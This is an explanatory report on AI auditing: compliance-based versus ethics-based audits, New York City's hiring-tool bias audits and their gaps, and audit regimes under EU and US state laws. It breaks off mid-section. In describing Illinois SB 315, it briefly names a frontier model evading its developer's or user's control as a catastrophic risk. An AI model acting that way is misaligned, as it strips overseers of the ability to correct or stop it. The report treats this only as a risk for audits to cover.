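# Compliance-based and ethics-based AI auditing: can an audit show that a system is right, not just accurate?

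## What are compliance-based and ethics-based AI audits?

An AI audit is a structured, independent assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a baseline set in advance. A compliance-based audit uses a law, a formal standard or an organisation's binding rules as its baseline, while an ethics-based audit uses ethical principles that go beyond what the law requires. Companies commission these audits, some governments require them, and researchers and journalists conduct them on their own initiative.

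A payroll case from Somalia shows why the choice of baseline matters. Tahir Jamal, a finance and compliance manager, led financial reforms there for a US government-funded education project. *AI Audits Numbers, Not Ethics* (Jamal, 2025) describes a mobile system that the project introduced to verify salaries and remove "ghost" teachers, names on the payroll that did not belong to working teachers. The system allowed the project to verify every teacher's payment. But teachers in remote regions often shared SIM cards to help colleagues withdraw their pay where there was no network. In the data, this sharing appeared as fraud. Jamal calls the sharing "a technical violation but a humanitarian necessity".

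That fraud flag runs three questions together.

- Is the output accurate? As a report that several people had used one SIM card, the flag was true. As a report of fraud it was false, since the teachers were real and the salaries were theirs.
- Does the conduct follow the rules? It did not. The rule also had a sensible purpose, because one person collecting several salaries on one card is just what ghost-teacher fraud would look like.
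- Is the treatment right? Neither the payment log nor the rule book settles whether a project should treat a teacher as a fraudster for helping a colleague. Someone has to weigh the purpose of the rule against the need that led people to break it, and may decide that the rule should change.

The case is one manager's recollection. Jamal gives no figures, does not report what happened to the teachers, and never says that the verification system used AI. Jamal is also criticizing machines that do the checking, whereas most writing on AI audits is about people who check machines. The argument applies to human auditors only to the extent that they also compare records with a fixed standard, which is how most definitions describe an audit.

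### The parts of an audit

Mökander's review of the field, *Auditing of AI* (2023), defines auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with predefined standards, regulations or norms. Such an audit needs a subject, a baseline, evidence, an independent auditor and an opinion.

The subject of an audit can be a person, an organisation, a technical system or a mixture of these. The baseline can be a regulation, a company's own values and policies, or a technical benchmark. Evidence may come from test queries, source code, system logs, documents or interviews. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists poor documentation and missing logs among the main obstacles to auditing AI.

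Auditors can be independent to different degrees. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, accept an auditor from inside the organisation, provided that the auditor works outside its regular chain of command. An audit opinion is the auditor's conclusion on how far the subject and the baseline agree. It differs from a certificate, which a third party issues to attest that someone has reached a certain status, and it does not tell managers what to do next. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, makes the same point about accountability, arguing that an audit produces information that other people have to understand and act on.

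Some definitions are less strict about the baseline. Diakopoulos quotes the 2026 book *Auditing AI*, which defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that concern an AI system. Since an expectation need not be written down, under this definition a researcher can audit a company against what the public reasonably expects of it, even if the company never agreed to the test.

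Audits are even looser in practice. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of how AI systems fit together with their surroundings, found more than 28 auditing approaches for 33 different qualities. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. More than half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role, and most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. The review concludes that this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing. A passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices* warns that vague and conflicting standards make it easier to "audit-wash" a system, meaning to give a false impression that it was rigorously vetted.

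### Technical, compliance-based and ethics-based audits

Mökander sorts AI audits by their baseline into technical, legal and ethics-based audits. For the Somali payroll, a technical auditor would measure how often the system matched a payment to the right teacher. A legal auditor would check the project's payments and its handling of personal data against the applicable laws. An ethics-based auditor might start from the principle of avoiding harm and count how many honest teachers went unpaid because of the flags.

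"Compliance-based" is slightly broader than Mökander's "legal" because it includes formal standards and an organisation's own rules. An audit against an organisation's own rules can be narrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies under which AI developers manage severe risks from their most capable models. It gave Anthropic 75% on external review for committing to roughly annual third-party reviews, which the company limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer working within that limit can report whether the company followed its procedure, but not whether the procedure reduces the risk.

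Mökander and colleagues define an ethics-based audit as one that assesses a system by its adherence to predefined ethics principles. They chose "ethics-based" over "ethical" because they did not mean an audit conducted ethically. They call it a "post-compliance" mechanism, meaning that it concerns conduct that may be lawful but still deserve scrutiny. They add that such an audit is not morally good in itself and cannot guarantee good outcomes. It depends on which principles an organisation picks and how sincerely it applies them.

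In practice the types overlap, and Mökander treats them as a continuum. Auditors who check legal compliance usually need technical methods to gather evidence, and a system that malfunctions or breaks the law will seldom be judged ethical. For example, in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa describes a recent audit in which a research group collected thousands of chatbot answers to questions about abortion law and scored them against the actual law in each US state. The answers were right about 78% of the time on average, but 99% in Vermont and only 44% in North Dakota. The group measured accuracy, a technical property, but its concern was who was affected by the errors, because accuracy was much lower in states with greater restrictions.

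*Impact Matters!* (2026) uses a different list, with five types of audit: compliance, ethics-based, technical, data and "empirical" audits, in which the auditor studies pairs of inputs and outputs. Studying these pairs is a way of gathering evidence, and an auditor could use it with any baseline. Much of the confusion over terms comes from mixing baselines with methods of gathering evidence, so it helps to ask both what the auditor compared the system with and how they examined it.

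Mökander also borrows a distinction from engineering, between building the system right and building the right system. In one of his examples, which concerns accuracy, a woman could not find work because a vetting program had confused her with someone of the same name and postcode who had an alleged criminal offence on file. A correct match would have benefited everyone involved, including the employer. His other example concerns whether people were treated rightly. The facial recognition company Clearview AI took billions of photographs from social media without the users' consent. Better matching would not have resolved the complaints, because people objected to what the company had built and how it had built it.

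### How auditors look, and who they are

In a narrow audit, the auditor feeds a system many inputs and infers how it behaves from the pattern of outputs, as Metaxa's group did with the chatbots. The auditor doesn't need the company's permission, so the method is well suited to detecting discrimination that the company may not want to discuss.

A broad audit examines how an organisation builds and runs its systems, including how it assembles training data, trains staff, tests a product before release and monitors it afterwards. If a narrow audit finds that a hiring tool ranks women lower, a broad one may trace the fault to unrepresentative data or careless testing. However, a broad audit depends on the company's cooperation. Mökander cites the objection of Alex Engler, a policy researcher, that without specific legislation a company can refuse access to its data and models. Mökander sees no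 conflict between narrow and broad audits and recommends combining them.

Internal and external auditors have different strengths. According to Verma and colleagues, internal auditors help developers improve a product before release and check it against outside regulation, but they seldom publish their results, and outsiders do not regard them as credible. External auditors may be specialist firms, official bodies, academics or civil society groups. They are more distant from the developer, but if they arrive after release, the harm may already have spread before anyone corrects the system. Diakopoulos would call a product team's review of its own work an evaluation or an assurance exercise, not an audit.

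An external auditor is not necessarily independent, since the company being audited often pays the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of leading AI companies, therefore recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between industry and audit work. It also proposes standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

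### Where the terms come from

The term "compliance-based" comes from accounting, where its original opposite was "risk-based". Modern financial auditing began in Britain in 1844, when Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. According to Mökander, auditors at first compared past transactions with an established baseline, and from the 1980s they also examined an organisation's processes to prevent problems. The Institute of Internal Auditors - Australia's *Evolution of Internal Audit* (2020) dates the change later, placing compliance auditing in the 1960s to 1980s and risk-based auditing in the 1990s to 2010s, but it covers only auditors who work inside organisations.

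*Are Organizations Actually Performing Risk-Based Audits?*, from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, explains that a risk-based auditor also uses questionnaires to check compliance, but weighs each response where another auditor might stop at yes or no. The risks considered are those that endanger the organisation's own mission and business objectives. A risk-based audit is therefore not by definition any closer to an ethics-based one, since a practice can be profitable and safe for the company but bad for the people it affects.

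The contrast between compliance and ethics developed separately in the study of how companies behave. In *Managing for Organizational Integrity*, Lynn Sharp Paine (1994) described an integrity-based approach to company ethics, which combines concern for the law with managers' responsibility for ethical behaviour, and contrasted it with compliance-oriented strategies. The integrity approach includes the law and adds to it, and later writers relate ethics-based audits to legal ones in the same way. In a later chapter that revisits the article, Paine argues that the distinction is still valid but that too few people understand it.

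Algorithm auditing also draws on the audit study, a field experiment social scientists use to detect discrimination. In a typical one, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under the names "Emily" and "Lakisha" and compare the replies. Economists at the US housing department developed the method in the 1970s to test for racial discrimination by landlords. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) wanted to apply it to internet platforms, and compared five designs: reading the code, questioning users, collecting a site's pages automatically, using programs that pose as users, and recruiting people to act as testers. They thought recruiting testers was the most promising, partly because using programs to pose as users risked breaking US computer crime law.

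Sandvig and colleagues opened with the case of SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960. It cut booking time from as much as three hours to a few minutes, and by the usual measures it succeeded. It also tended to list American's own flights first, even when they were longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that American had built the system for this preferential display. Sandvig and colleagues concluded that an algorithm may need public scrutiny even when its users are satisfied and nobody has broken a law.

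Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, combined ethics principles with the formal audit. They say ethics-based auditing concerns what people ought to do "over and above the existing regulation". The auditor identifies and makes visible the values that a system already embodies, rather than trying to write ethics down as code. Mökander's later review recognises two traditions within ethics-based auditing. Some auditors work with a company to provide assurance, as accountants do, and others work against its wishes to expose harm, as the discrimination studies did.

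### The main positions

In 2023 Mökander found that empirical research had not yet confirmed the claimed benefits or limits of AI auditing, so the positions rested largely on argument. Jamal holds that no automated check can judge ethics, because only people can decide what an anomaly means and what is right. Mökander and Floridi hold that an audit can support ethical judgement by making a system's values explicit, though it cannot replace individual reflection. *Impact Matters!* proposes widening audits to cover an AI project's purpose and its effects on the public interest, and *Fairness Audits as Theater* points to the unequal power between a system and the people it affects, which fairness metrics do not measure. Mökander also reports the sociologist Mona Sloane's argument that toothless audits can do harm by lending legitimacy to dangerous systems.

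## What did New York City's mandatory bias audits show?

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented trial of compliance-based AI auditing. Since 5 July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain hiring software to commission a yearly "bias audit" of it and post the results on their websites. Two groups of researchers have collected the results, and the New York State Comptroller has examined how the city enforces the law. They found that few employers had published an audit, the published figures had large gaps, and the city rarely checked them.

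### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers any "automated employment decision tool", which it defines as a computational process, based on machine learning, statistics or similar techniques, that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed that phrase in a 2023 rule. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that gives a résumé score and an interview equal weight is therefore not covered by the law.

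An employer covered by the law may use the tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

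The auditor's task is mostly to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

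A ratio of 0.80 exactly meets the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a US federal guideline under which agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the top group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is not the legal test of discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace civil rights law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio of 0.75 or 0.85 therefore does not by itself show whether an employer has discriminated.

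Local Law 144 does not require a tool to meet any threshold, even this one. DCWP's rule includes an example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which 25% of Asian women score above the median, against 75% of Hispanic men, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

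Another example in the rule shows how unstable the ratios can be. A résumé screener selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.79, the only one below 0.8 in the example. Selecting one more of these women would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The rule also lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of applicants, and these women made up less than 1%. If the auditor had done so, they would still have had to publish the group's numbers and justify the omission.

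### What the published audits contain

DCWP keeps no public register of audits, so Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had to search for them. The six researchers spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking through employers' careers pages, privacy policies and job descriptions, visiting auditors' websites and using search engines. Finding one audit on an auditor's website sometimes led them to several more. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the researchers began saving permanent copies.

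By early November 2024, researchers had 44 reports covering 116 audits, each concerning a particular tool and job position. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, much of which has automated features, though not all of it would fall under the law.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. An audit that compares a dozen or more groups, some of them tiny, has many chances to produce one low ratio, so the 53% figure does not mean that half of the tools discriminate. A high ratio is not reassuring either, because of the data behind it.

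The most common problem was missing demographic information. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Auditors must report the number of these applicants, but they leave them out of the ratios. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, and rejects 20 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. The audit would report that women were selected at 84% of the rate for men, but if all 20 were women, the true figure would be 70%.

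| Who the 20 unrecorded applicants were | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so left out | 50/100 = 0.50 | 42/100 = 0.42 | 0.84 (women) |
| All women | 50/100 = 0.50 | 42/120 = 0.35 | 0.70 (women) |
| All men | 50/120 = 0.417 | 42/100 = 0.42 | 0.99 (men) |

The employer would publish 0.84, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The true figure could be well below the threshold, or the two groups could have fared almost equally.

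Gerchick and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the real audits. If a group has *a* recorded applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). The lower bound is the rate if every unrecorded applicant belonged to the group and was rejected, and the upper bound is the rate if every one belonged to it and was selected. Dividing by the top group's published rate gives bounds on the impact ratio. For 70% of the ratios, the lower bound was below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the unrecorded applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the recorded ones, the share dropped to 28%.

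Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rule permits "test data" when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither data set could show how the tool treated real candidates.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, but employers that share a tool may pool their records, and readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and these audits seemed to include results from the same analyses. If one of these employers had set a much stricter cut-off than the others, the pooled figures could have hidden the effect of that cut-off.

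The scoring rate also poorly reflects how employers use scores, since few of them advance everyone above the median. In another invented case, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. The employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 15 men and 5 women. The women's ratio at that cut-off is 0.05/0.15 = 0.33, but the law does not require anyone to calculate it.

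Vendors and auditors still drew broad conclusions from these figures. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect. The law does not require a verdict, so it gives no guidance on when an auditor may offer one.

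### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as job seekers would, in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that inform candidates about a tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

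Wright and colleagues argue that nobody outside the companies can know whether the other 95% were breaking the law, a situation they call "null compliance". An employer may have no audit on its website because it uses no such tool, or because it has decided that its tool does not "substantially assist" its decisions. It may not have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have hidden its audit or posted it somewhere obscure. Some of these employers are violating the law and others are not, but a job seeker can't tell which. Two employers can use an identical tool and have different legal duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the output.

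When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said that the law did not apply to them.

Several employers had posted the same report as their vendor, which left 13 unique reports containing 386 impact ratios. Only nine were below 0.8. The paper gives the share above the threshold as 96%, although nine out of 386 would leave nearly 98%. This high share is compatible with Gerchick's 53%, which counts *audits* with at least one low ratio and comes from a larger, later sample.

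Wright and colleagues doubt that the tools in use are as even-handed as the published audits suggest. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though the researchers could not establish why. Employers have a financial incentive to withhold low ratios. Ignoring the law could cost an employer at most $547,500 a year, by the researchers' estimate, while publishing a low ratio may give the EEOC or a private plaintiff evidence for a far more expensive discrimination case. This evidence of selective publication is indirect, but it is a good reason not to treat the published ratios as typical of hiring software in the city.

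### How the city enforced the law

The State Comptroller's audit, dated 2 December 2025, covered enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged the system "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential instances. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which has a stake in the subject because it produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's sample.) None of the 17 has been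 proved, and the count does not show how many of the 32 companies were involved.

DCWP took the list of 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, the employer of some of Gerchick's team. Every company on it had already published an audit, so the review could not reveal anything about employers that had not, which is where the worst violations would be.

The city relied on complaints to find those employers, and it received only two in the whole period, according to Hoodline (2026). When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Job seekers are also unlikely to complain about a tool if they do not know it assessed them.

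In June 2025, DCWP's then commissioner told the City Council that the agency had no special expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). After the audit, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all of the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified.

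The agency has since changed more than the law has. In August 2026, the city's official page, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still listed the 2021 law and the same rule. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over early that year, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has more money and staff and a research and analytics division. It names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The city has also enacted *Local Law No. 25*, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Connecticut drew on the New York law for its own rules, which take effect in October 2027, but left out the audit. According to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), employers there will have to give applicants and employees written notice,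 and courts may consider an employer's voluntary anti-bias testing.

### What the auditors did not have to examine

Better enforcement would produce more audits and more accurate ones, but their scope would still be narrow. An auditor under Local Law 144 compares how often a tool favours different groups, and need not check whether it can identify good employees. A tool that scored applicants at random would do very well, since with enough applicants every group's ratio would be close to 1.00. This is a practical concern. In *New Research*, Consumer Reports recalls a reporter who tested an AI interview app by answering only in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competency in English.

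The auditor also does not have to consider whether an employer should use the tool at all. In the "culture fit" example, the auditor compares groups' scores without asking what culture fit means or whether it is a fair reason to reject someone. The required calculations leave out age, disability and pregnancy. They also do not compare the tool with the human recruiters who might otherwise make the decision, so an applicant who reads that a tool has a ratio of 0.78 cannot tell whether a person would have treated her group better or worse.

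Wright and colleagues nevertheless defend the law as a first step. They think it is most likely to do good inside companies, by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Publication has also helped, whether or not job seekers read the reports. Because employers had to post their figures, outside researchers could calculate what the missing data might conceal and spot the random scores, and the Comptroller could show that the city had overlooked possible violations. Both groups of researchers propose requiring employers to submit audits in a standard format to a public register. Wright and colleagues would also extend the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result.

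## What do audits under newer AI laws and standards certify?

New York's Local Law 144 makes auditors calculate the rate at which a hiring tool favours each group. Most newer regimes have them check documents and procedures instead. An organisation that passes has usually shown that it has the required controls and follows them. The auditor may not have measured how the system treats people, and will rarely have considered whether anyone should use it. Some of the regimes below involve no outside auditor.

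| Regime | Who writes the baseline | Who checks | What a pass means | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act conformity assessment | EU legislators, with detail from standards bodies | Usually the provider; sometimes an outside body | The system meets the requirements for high-risk AI | Whether this use of AI is justified |
| EU fundamental-rights impact assessment | EU legislators | The organisation using the system | No pass or fail; the organisation has described the risks and its plans for them | Whether the risks are worth taking |
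| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies, plus the organisation's own policy | A certification body | The organisation runs a conforming management system | Whether a particular AI system treats people well |
| EU Digital Services Act audit | EU legislators, plus codes the platform has signed | An independent auditor | The platform met its duties to assess and reduce risks | How to weigh harm against free expression |
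| Illinois SB 315 | State legislators, plus the developer's own framework | An independent auditor, from 2028 | The developer substantially complied with the law | Whether the developer's risk limits are strict enough |
| California and New York frontier AI laws | State legislators, plus the developer's own framework | The developer, subject to state enforcement | No certificate | Whether the limits are strict enough |
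| White House accord | The developer | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator | The developer's controls work | Whether they address the right risks |
| NIST framework | A US federal agency, plus the organisation's own goals | The organisation | No certificate | Whether the organisation's decision to proceed was right |

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others have uses that the Act lists as sensitive, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and public benefits. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements.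 These cover risk management, training data, documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses itself. Under the "internal control" procedure, it checks its quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No independent person has to take part, so this is not an audit in the usual sense, although a provider can bring in outside help or follow an ethics-based procedure such as capAI.

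Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the main exception. Their providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied recognised standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess conformity. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) describes the notified body's task as "to audit documentation of compliance". The body can also run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. AI in regulated products goes through the procedure that already applies to the product, which often involves a notified body too.

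Suppose a company sells city councils a tool that assesses who is eligible for housing benefit. This use is on the list, so the company assesses its own tool. It might find that the training data represent the cities' claimants well, that the logs are complete and that the error rate is as low as the instructions state. The tool would then conform, but the company would not have to consider whether software should assess claims for housing benefit at all.

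These requirements do not apply yet. EU legislators postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. As Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) explain in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, the delay gives the EU time to complete standards and guidance.

### Can standards bodies settle value questions?

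The missing standards matter because the Act states many of its requirements in general terms. For example, a provider must reduce its system's risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, to write more exact specifications. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one of these "harmonised standards" in the EU's Official Journal, any provider that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. A provider may use its own solution instead, but must then show that it is adequate, so most will probably follow the standards.

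Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, argue that standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to settle the value questions that arise in writing standards. Specifying "fairness", for example, requires deciding which inequalities between groups are tolerable. Standard-setting is technical and tends to exclude the public, so if the standards bodies decide such questions themselves, a few experts will make a political choice for everyone. The bodies could avoid this by writing down only what people already agree on, as one major standards body has mostly done in the past. But then AI developers would decide what fairness requires wherever people disagree.

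Laux and colleagues prefer standards that require "ethical disclosure by default", meaning minimum tests, documentation and public reporting. In the housing benefit case, such a standard would require the company to measure and publish the gap between the error rates for disabled claimants and for everyone else. It would leave the decision about what gap is acceptable to people with the authority to make it, such as the elected council.

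A defender of compliance-based auditing can reply that the law already embodies ethical choices made by people with a democratic mandate. The EU AI Act bans some practices outright, including building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet, which critics objected to in Clearview AI's case. An auditor can now reject such a database by applying a rule, without settling an ethical argument first. The Commission also keeps some control over the standards, since it can decline to recognise one or adopt its own "common specifications".

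This reply is convincing where legislators wrote a clear rule, as they did with scraping. It is weaker for a term like "acceptable" risk, because legislators required a limit but left other people to set it. A provider that meets the limit in a standard therefore cannot claim that elected representatives chose it.

### Management systems and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to govern its development or use of AI. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess risks, consider how its systems could affect individuals and society, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists controls, such as recording where data came from and giving staff a way to report concerns. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies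 the omission.

Separate certification bodies, not ISO itself, certify organisations. They examine an organisation's records, interview staff, and check a sample of its work to see whether people follow the processes. Certificates normally last three years, with shorter checks in between.

The certificate covers the management system, within a scope the organisation defines, and does not certify the results of any particular AI system. If the housing benefit company held one, a council could infer that the company had a process for assessing the tool's effects on claimants and acting on what it found. The company might still have followed every step and decided that wrongly rejecting one eligible family in twenty was tolerable. A certification auditor could challenge a missing assessment or a decision that contradicted the company's own criteria, but the standard sets no maximum rejection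 rate for the auditor to apply.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself give a provider the presumption of conformity under the EU AI Act. CEN and CENELEC are writing separate standards for that purpose. The Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas an organisation building a management system starts from its own objectives.

### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

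The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Each company must identify the "systemic risks" of its service, then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Terzis and colleagues list four categories of risk: the spread of illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, effects on democratic processes, and other social harms, such as those to public health.

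The auditor checks whether the company has met these and other duties in the Act and kept to any voluntary codes it has signed. The opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the auditor makes recommendations, the company has a month to report how it will carry them out or to justify not doing so.

*The argument for holistic AI audits*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, calls these "governance audits" and contrasts them with New York's "outcome audits". Auditors of platforms examine the procedures for reducing risk but, unlike New York's auditors, do not have to examine a system's outputs. They could therefore miss "well-intentioned but ultimately ineffective safeguards". For example, a platform's staff might faithfully follow a detailed procedure for keeping posts that promote extreme dieting away from teenagers, yet teenagers might still see the posts.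 The Commission's audit rules allow auditors to test algorithms, so a thorough auditor could discover this.

An auditor who looks only at outcomes can miss how they were produced. An employer could raise the scores of lower-ranked groups until a hiring tool's impact ratios looked balanced. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids changing scores on the basis of characteristics such as race, but an auditor could not detect the change from the published ratios. *The argument for holistic AI audits* therefore recommends examining both the process and the results.

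Even an auditor who did both would need to decide what "reasonable" and "proportionate" mean. A platform can usually reduce exposure to harmful posts by hiding more of them, but this also hides more legitimate speech. Terzis and colleagues observe that the law requires companies to assess their algorithms but doesn't specify a method, which leaves them wide flexibility. They also warn that the habits traditional audit firms bring to the work could erode important parts of the law.

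### Frontier AI developers in Illinois, California and New York

Three US states now regulate developers of "frontier models", which their laws define as foundation models (general-purpose models that others can build on) trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

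California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both require large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither requires an independent audit. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess its risks, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate".

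Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), signed in July 2026, requires an annual independent audit of each large frontier developer from January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the new checks "safety audits of frontier AI models". Latham & Watkins call them compliance audits, which is more exact because the auditor checks the developer against the Act. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommends ways to improve compliance. In the report, the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for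 them have real authority. This could reveal, for instance, that a head of safety has no power to delay a release.

The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, though the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

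Audits under SB 315 also cover a limited set of harms. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A model that gave worse medical advice to poorer patients would fall outside this definition, however many people it affected.

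### When the developer's own framework is weak

The Act, as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. An audit of compliance with the Act therefore partly checks whether the developer has kept its own promises. The Act lists the topics that a framework must cover, including how the developer defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets the developer set their level.

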